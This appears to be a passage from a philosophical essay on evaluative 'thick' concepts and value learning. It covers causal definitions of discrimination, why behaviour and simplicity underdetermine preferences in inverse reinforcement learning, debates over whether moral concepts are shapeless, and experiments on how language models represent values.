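Mossé and colleagues instead use two causal models at different levels of detail. Suppose a trainer has taught a bird to peck at anything red. In the detailed model, the bird pecks because the object is crimson, and in the simpler one, because it is red. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without changing its shade, so "red" and "crimson" do not belong in the same model. They can belong to separate models, with a rule that assigns each shade to a colour. The simpler model is a good abstraction of the detailed one if changing the colour in the first has the same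 effect as changing the shade in the second. Race could likewise be a variable in a simple model, with variables such as names, schooling and ancestry in the detailed one. Modularity then has to hold only within each model.

This answers the objection from modularity and makes sense of well-known experiments. In one, researchers sent employers CVs that differed only in the applicant's name, and those with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more invitations to interview. If names are part of what makes up race, changing the name is one way of changing race in the simple model.

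But somebody has to write the rule that connects the models. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a CV might lower the chance of an interview by three percentage points, and changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university, might lower it by one. The effect of race could then be three points, one point or some average, and the facts about employers do not determine which. Mossé and colleagues hold that the answer depends partly on why discrimination matters. They also deny that any purely non-normative boundary separates race or gender from its social surroundings.

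In a case before the United States Supreme Court, an employer had fired a man because he was attracted to men. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenting judges compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. The two sides could agree about everything the employer did or would have done and still disagree about whether it was sex discrimination, because they differed on which features to change along with sex.

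Mossé and colleagues also separate two causal questions that a definition of discrimination could be based on. Suppose a parent forbids a girl called Oona to watch *Game of Thrones* "because she is a child". One question is what would have happened if she had been an adult. The other is what would have happened if society had a different idea of childhood. A model can represent either question, but they lead to different definitions of discrimination, and Mossé and colleagues do not choose between them.

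Mossé and colleagues, who defend formal definitions, allow moral argument to shape the description of the categories. This concedes more than their critics Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask for, since they hope for a description that comes before the moral argument. If Mossé and colleagues are right, nobody can choose the fixed part of a definition of discrimination before knowing the values. The values may still be separate in another sense. Someone could choose the rule because she thinks it bad for a society to keep some groups in a low position, and she can say so without using the word "discrimination". But if the only way to choose the rule is to ask which changes would reveal discrimination, the definition depends on the concept it was meant to define.

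Kohler-Hausmann's explanation of the CV experiments suggests that the thinner route is often available. She accepts that the experiments are evidence of discrimination, and says they convince people because most of us believe that people with the same credentials should be treated the same. That belief would also fill in part of Dwork's metric, by setting the distance between two applicants with the same credentials at 0.

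### Intelligence

The word "intelligent", which designers of tests for AI systems use, may also be thick. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue in *Making Intelligence* that "intelligent", in the sense that comes in degrees, both describes a person's abilities and praises them. Which abilities count depends partly on what people value, which varies between and within cultures.

Like Ward and colleagues with "intend", some psychologists have tried to avoid the problem by using a technical term. They study *g*, a statistical factor that accounts for the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that *g* covers only the most general level of ability, and that researchers still have to decide how to divide up and test more specific abilities. Researchers often validate a test by checking whether it predicts success in activities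 that people consider important, so the validation depends on what people value.

They apply the same argument to benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. Suppose one system scores 90 in mathematics and 50 in reading, and another scores 60 and 70. If the two subjects count equally, the first system wins by 70 to 65. If reading counts three times as much, the second wins by 67.5 to 60. Changing the weighting doesn't change either system's answers, and a computer can calculate each average exactly, but someone first has to decide how much reading should count.

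## Learning the missing values from behaviour and language

A designer who leaves a placeholder in a definition has to fill it eventually. Few people could write down a utility function for everything they care about, so many AI researchers hope that a machine can learn one by watching people or reading what they write. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine starts with a reward function, which assigns numbers to situations and actions, and looks for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour.

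### Three explanations of one habit

Suppose Nadia can spend each evening phoning her mother or watching television, and she always phones. The obvious explanation is that she prefers phoning and acts on her preference. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that very different explanations fit any behaviour just as well. They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all her biases. If π is her policy, a pair (p, R) fits her whenever p(R) = π. Applied to Nadia, their proof gives at least three pairs:

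| Explanation | Reward for phoning | Reward for television | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Chooses the higher reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Chooses the lower reward |
| Rule-following | 0 | 0 | Always phones |

An AI that accepted the rational explanation would help her make the phone call. If it accepted the anti-rational one, it would try to stop her, and if it thought she was only following a rule, it would have no reason to do either.

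Watching Nadia for longer would not help, because she will phone under all three explanations. Observing her in new situations would not help either, because for any complete policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Even asking her would not settle the matter, since her answer is also behaviour and an anti-rational planner can produce the words "I love phoning".

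The AI also cannot guarantee low regret by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the AI does, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible.

#### Why simplicity does not help

Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and scientists usually choose a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether a preference for simplicity would also pick out the right explanation of a person's behaviour. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation.

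Suppose the shortest program for Nadia's policy across every situation she could face has a million bits. We can compute that policy from any pair that fits her, so no such pair can be much shorter than the program. We can also build a rational, an anti-rational or a rule-following pair from the policy with a few extra lines of code, such as "reward whatever this policy does", so all three are about as short as an explanation can be.

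For a real person, even this rational pair is a bad explanation, because it implies that Nadia wanted everything she brought about, including losing her keys. A sensible explanation is that she wants to keep her keys but is forgetful. But we can also reverse this explanation by changing the sign of the reward and having the planner pursue the opposite, which makes the explanation only a few bits longer. So we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

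Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that sensible explanations are much longer than the degenerate ones, because they contain precise information about biases. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full explanation has to include the size of that difference. If a sensible pair were 100 bits longer, a standard simplicity preference, which halves the probability for each extra bit, would make it about 10³⁰ times less likely. This part of the argument is a conjecture, because proving it would require a definition of "sensible", and anyone who had one would probably have solved the original problem.

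#### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation. One such assumption might be that a woman who swears when she finds her keys missing did not mean to lose them.

A learning procedure therefore needs an evaluative assumption about what counts as a mistake before it has learned any values. Some such assumptions are uncontroversial. Nobody seriously thinks that Nadia is anti-rational, and a designer who excludes that possibility is hardly imposing her own morality. But observers may disagree about whether a man who gambles away his wages is making a mistake or enjoying himself. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different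 ways. They also cite experiments on the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles in which many people's choices are inconsistent with any assignment of utilities to money. People in these experiments disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

### When the theory of behaviour is correct

Most researchers avoid this result by fixing the planner in advance. They often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often than worse ones. In the standard version, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is how good the action is and β is how reliably the person chooses well. If phoning is worth 2 more to Nadia than television and β is 1, she phones on 88 per cent of evenings. She would choose television less often if she cared more about phoning, so the frequency of her mistakes is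 evidence of how much she cares.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much an AI can learn under such assumptions. If the person really is noisily rational, and the AI will act in the same environment in which it observed her, many reward functions still fit her behaviour, but they all rank every policy in the same order, so the AI can use any of them. An AI that instead assumes she always acts optimally can learn which policies are best but usually not how the rest compare, because a person who never makes mistakes doesn't reveal which mistakes would be worse.

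#### A more punctual bus

This reassurance no longer holds when the environment changes. Suppose walking to work is worth 7 to Nadia, while the bus, which is on time half the time, is worth 5 on average. She may not mind when the bus arrives, so that every bus journey is worth 5, or a punctual bus may be worth 10 and a late one 0. She would behave the same way in both cases.

Then the company improves the service, and the bus is on time on 90 per cent of days. The bus is still worth 5 if she doesn't care about punctuality, but 9 if she does. An AI that plans her journey should have her walk in the first case and take the bus in the second, but it can't tell from what it has observed which case it is in.

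Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of failure is possible however small the change in the environment is. For example, if a punctual bus were worth 1,000,000 and a late one −999,990, the average would still be 5, but raising the chance of a punctual bus from 50 to 50.01 per cent would raise the average to about 205. Nobody has such extreme preferences about buses, but to rule them out a designer needs an assumption about what people's rewards are like, and people's behaviour in the old environment does not provide one. Skalse and Abate similarly prove that a reward function an AI learned from someone who discounts the future at one rate may be badly wrong if the AI plans with a different rate.

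These theorems are about what can be guaranteed, so an AI may still do well if people's rewards happen to be mild. But an AI helper is useful largely because it changes people's circumstances, and the reassuring theorem does not cover AIs that do.

#### When the theory is slightly wrong

Nobody is exactly noisily rational, so an AI that assumes people are will be somewhat wrong about them. If the AI only has to find the best policy, this need not matter, as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation. If it has to rank all policies correctly, it can be wrong only about the value of β. An AI that assumes perfect rationality can't tolerate any error in that assumption.

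Even the weakest of these requirements is easy to break. Suppose Nadia would rather phone, but she is so tired after work that she watches television on four evenings out of five. An AI that assumes noisy rationality will conclude that she prefers television. To reach the correct answer, it must treat her tiredness as an obstacle rather than as one of her wishes, as in the problem of the missing keys. In the earlier study by Ashkinaze and colleagues, language models usually attributed a user's choices to a superficial taste when a deeper value fitted equally well, which suggests that this difficulty also arises in practice.

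### Kosoy's reply

Kosoy thinks that an AI can infer a utility function from behaviour, using the measure of agency with which she excludes contrived goals in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. In outline, the score of a goal as an explanation of a policy is

(length of the shortest program that does at least as well at the goal) − (length of the shortest description of the goal).

Her full version also counts the length of the agent's prior beliefs. Suppose the shortest program for a strong chess player's policy has 1,000 bits. With made-up but plausible lengths, the scores might be:

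| Goal | Bits needed to do as well | Bits needed to state the goal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at chess | 900 | 100 | 800 |
| Make exactly this player's moves | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Lose at chess | 10 | 100 | −90 |
| Nothing, since every outcome is worth 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The goal of losing scores badly because a program that resigns immediately achieves it better than this player does. The measure thus rules out the contrived, anti-rational and rule-following explanations.

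It can do so because it assumes from the start that a goal explains behaviour only if the behaviour serves it. Armstrong and Mindermann would presumably call this a normative assumption, so the two sides are closer than they seem. Their theorems show that behaviour and simplicity are not enough to infer someone's goals, and Kosoy adds success as a third criterion. This is reasonable, because a person can hardly have a goal that she reliably and skilfully defeats.

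It is less clear whether this is sufficient. Judged only by her evenings, tired Nadia does better at watching television than at phoning her mother. But the measure considers her whole policy, and wanting to phone might also explain why she apologises to her mother at weekends and looks for a less tiring job. Kosoy also wants the policy to include more than outward behaviour, and speculates that it could include some of a person's inner mental life, which might help to distinguish exhaustion from indifference.

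Her conjecture that behaviour determines an ideal agent's utility function, up to differences of scale, was false as she first stated it. Even a true version would apply only to agents like AIXI.

This creates a difficulty for Physicalist Superimitation, Kosoy's design for an AI that works out what its user wants and pursues it more effectively than the user could. The AI could presumably infer the utility function perfectly only from a user who was already so capable that there was nothing to improve. With an ordinary user, errors in the inferred function might cancel out the benefit of the AI's greater ability. Kosoy suggests giving the AI an advantage, such as more senses or more computing power, but she has not proved that the gain would outweigh the errors.

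### Whether a learnable word must have a pattern

People have already sorted a vast number of acts with words such as "cruel" and "kind", and a machine might learn to do the same without first working out anyone's utility function. In his disentangling argument, McDowell claims that an outsider could not learn to sort acts this way without grasping the concerns behind the words.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that moral judgements must follow a pattern in the descriptive facts. In their example, we learn that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. We then learn that breaking it saved a life, and decide that the act was right. Finally we learn that many more people died as a result, and return to our original judgement. Each new description changes the verdict. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

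1. Whether a moral word applies to an act depends on what the act is like in value-free respects.
2. People learn the word from a limited number of examples and can then apply it to new cases.
3. If the examples shared no value-free pattern, they would give no guidance about new cases.
4. So there is a value-free pattern, whether or not anyone can state it.

Step 3 is persuasive if one imagines a learner who has only a list of verdicts. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 kinds of act. A learner who has heard verdicts on 100 of them could extend the word to the other 924 in 2⁹²⁴ ways, and without a pattern she would have no reason to prefer one way to another.

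#### A pattern that only insiders can see

McDowell had already described a possibility that step 3 leaves out. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes a passage in which McDowell says that however many cases we list in value-free terms, those terms may give us no way to group just these cases together. We may need to understand the evaluative word itself to see why they belong together. On this view, the examples do have something in common, but they guide the learner only if she shares the evaluation or can imagine sharing it.

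Humour provides a comparison. Suppose Tom laughs at some jokes about trains, a few puns and one way of saying "Tuesday". A friend with the same sense of humour can predict which new jokes he will like by noticing whether they make her want to laugh. She doesn't need a theory of what the jokes have in common, and they might have nothing in common except that they make people like Tom and her laugh.

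Jackson, Pettit and Smith could answer that "makes people like Tom laugh" is a value-free pattern involving both jokes and people, which someone with no sense of humour could establish by recording when they laugh. Similarly, cruel acts might be those that produce a certain reaction in people with certain concerns. This answer works if a scientist can identify the reaction without evaluative words, for instance by measuring brain activity, but not if the only way to identify it is as the experience of finding something cruel.

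Philosophers have not settled whether evaluative concepts are shapeless. In *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013), Tsu concludes that the argument of Jackson and his colleagues is not compelling and that there is some good reason to believe in shapelessness. Väyrynen says that the strongest conclusion he has seen anyone explicitly defend is that evaluative concepts are shapeless for all we know, and he replies that for all he knows they are not.

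Two of his other points bear on machines, although he does not discuss machines himself. Shapelessness is a claim about what is possible in principle, so a pattern too complicated for anyone to think or put into words still counts as a shape. A neural network with billions of adjustable numbers might contain such a pattern. He also argues that shapelessness is not unique to evaluation. The cases of pain or belief may share no pattern that one could state in non-psychological terms. People still learn both words easily, although they have pains and beliefs of their own to go by.

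A designer who asks people only what is good, and never what is cruel, may still face this problem. Roberts reads McDowell's remarks as being about evaluation in general, not especially about thick concepts. If she is right, "good" may also lack a value-free pattern.

### A language model that uses "cruel" correctly

Suppose a language model applies "cruel" to new cases as well as most adults do. None of the philosophers above discusses such a model, but their positions suggest two explanations. The model may have found an enormously complicated value-free pattern in the acts. Or it may have learned what people care about and use that to predict which acts they would call cruel.

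A language model's correct use of the word does not by itself refute McDowell, because the model may have learned that use by modelling people's evaluations. It would then be like Williams's anthropologist, who predicts a community's verdicts by grasping concerns she need not share. A model that has read people's complaints, apologies and quarrels is not an outsider to human values in the sense McDowell's premise requires. The premise would be false if the model had instead found a value-free pattern.

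The difference matters to a designer too. If people's concerns changed, a model that works from those concerns could adjust its verdicts, while a model with a fixed pattern would go on using "cruel" as people did when they wrote its training text.

#### Tests that could separate the explanations

To test whether a model's use of "cruel" depends on what people care about, a researcher could invent a people who care far more about their names than about physical pain, describe them without using "cruel" or any similar word, and ask the model which acts they would call cruel. The model should rank taking away a child's name as a joke above slapping him, but if it had learned only a fixed pattern from English usage, it would probably put the slap first. The researcher would need to invent many such concerns, so that the model was unlikely to have read about them all, and compare its answers with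 those of human readers.

A model that passed would be factoring "cruel", with the invented concerns as the separately given values, so passing would support both McDowell's view of outsiders and the placeholder strategy. But the rule F would be somewhere in the network's billions of numbers, where a designer could not read it directly.

A more direct test would try to create an outsider by removing evaluative language from a model's training text. Researchers could then show the model acts that people had labelled cruel or not cruel, and test it on a kind of case missing from the examples, such as Putnam's man who ruins a young person's talent without causing her obvious pain. If the model did as well as one with ordinary training, that would count against premise 2. But the filtered text would still describe people weeping, fleeing or taking revenge, and the model might reconstruct their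 evaluations from that. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because the model might have learned less in general.

Researchers could also look for activity inside an ordinary model that tracks how bad something is for a person, suppress it, and see whether the model could still recognise cruelty. If the model could no longer apply "cruel" correctly but could still apply "painful" and "loud", it was probably relying on an evaluation. No one seems to have published any of these tests on a thick term.

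#### What experiments have found

Several experiments have examined how language models represent values in general. In the most detailed one, Liu and colleagues compared internal activity with written descriptions. For each value, a model wrote some responses that supported it and others that opposed it. One of the researchers' methods was to subtract the model's average internal activity on the opposing responses from its average on the supporting ones. This gave each value its own direction, and the researchers could measure how similar two directions were.

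They compared these similarities with the effects of training on single values, which they measured in 11,188 scenarios where two values recommend different actions. They scored each effect as the fraction of the remaining gap to full agreement that training closed, so raising a model's agreement with a value from 60 to 80 per cent scores 0.5. Examples of behaviour predicted these scores much better than written descriptions did, even with the same kind of text-comparison software, but not as well as internal activity.

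Anyone who has tried to define courage will find this plausible, but it is weak evidence about whether evaluative concepts are shapeless, because the researchers described values and did not try to say in value-free words what a concept applies to.

Liu and colleagues also found that different models treat much the same values as similar. Across eight combinations of model and training method, the average rank correlation was 0.84. The models all come from two families, Olmo and Qwen, and the average for pairs with one model from each family was about 0.83. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could say that the models agree because there is a pattern to find. McDowell could answer that they all learned from human writing and picked up the same human outlook from it.

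*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar resemblance between models and people. It uses moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into a few basic kinds such as care, fairness and loyalty. The researchers used short stories to find directions in the models' internal activity that correspond to these kinds. They found that models separate them in much the same way as people who label text, and learn to do so during pretraining, when they are only learning to predict text. The paper concludes that the models have "structured moral geometries".

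Separation alone does not show how a model achieves it. Stories about care tend to contain injuries and stories about loyalty tend to contain groups, so some of the separation could come from subject matter rather than values. The timing is more informative because it suggests that a model can acquire these distinctions before anyone trains it to behave well, as one would expect if they help it predict what people write.

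Models are less consistent when they write about their own moral concepts. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), the models had to arrange 15 ethical terms along three dimensions. Several sorted them into positive and negative, which is close to a thin evaluation. Others separated personal character from justice in society, or what is permissible from what is obligatory. These answers may reveal little about how the models apply the terms, just as a person can recognise cruelty without being able to explain how.

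### Categories whose borders lie inside people

Today's language models learn by predicting human writing, which is an obvious reason for them to acquire human categories. In an online exchange, Yudkowsky and Wentworth disagreed about whether AIs with very different minds would also acquire them.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2024 that he would not be surprised to find a concept of electrons inside an AI, since electrons are part of the environment it has to predict. He expected larger differences between AI and human concepts when they concern possible actions, and the largest when their borders depend on the thinker's own internals, as with "easy to understand". Easiness is not in the environment, and an AI that never experiences anything like effort might have no such category and instead sort problems by which of seven methods works on them. He thinks human values and corrigibility also depend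 heavily on internals, and that most people overlook this because they project their own borders onto the world.

Wentworth replied about a year and a half later. He agreed that an AI would not use "easy to understand" in its own thinking the way a person does. But he thought, though he was not confident, that "easy for a human to understand" might be a natural category for any mind that has to predict humans. If so, designers could use the category, provided they did not expect the AI to care about it. He also suggested that corrigibility might not depend on internals. Yudkowsky had described corrigibility through an AI that imagines building another AI, but perhaps one could identify the resulting behaviour directly.

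Neither Yudkowsky nor Wentworth mentions thick concepts, but their dispute is close to the one about outsiders. Yudkowsky's AI lacks the concern that determines what belongs in the category, whereas Wentworth's AI represents that concern as a fact about somebody else. The experiments on language models fit Wentworth's expectation better, though they provide little evidence about an AI that learned mainly from physics or engineering and had few people to predict.

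Wentworth's argument also addresses only part of what filling a placeholder requires. An AI can accurately predict which acts people call cruel and still have no tendency to avoid them. He doubts that current machine-learning methods can reliably give an AI whatever goal its builders choose.

Other participants discussed how far the predictions would extend. One argued that an AI that predicts people would also represent what they would value after further thought, much as a teacher can predict her students' mistakes more easily if she knows the right answer. Another replied that people's values may not lead to any single answer.

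Suppose a technician pauses a simulated patient for ten years without telling her family. Nobody has yet had to decide whether this is cruel. A good model of people might predict that most would say no at first, yes after a week's thought, and no again after hearing the best arguments on each side. All three predictions could be correct, but choosing which answer should fill the placeholder requires a normative assumption that more observation of the same people would not supply.
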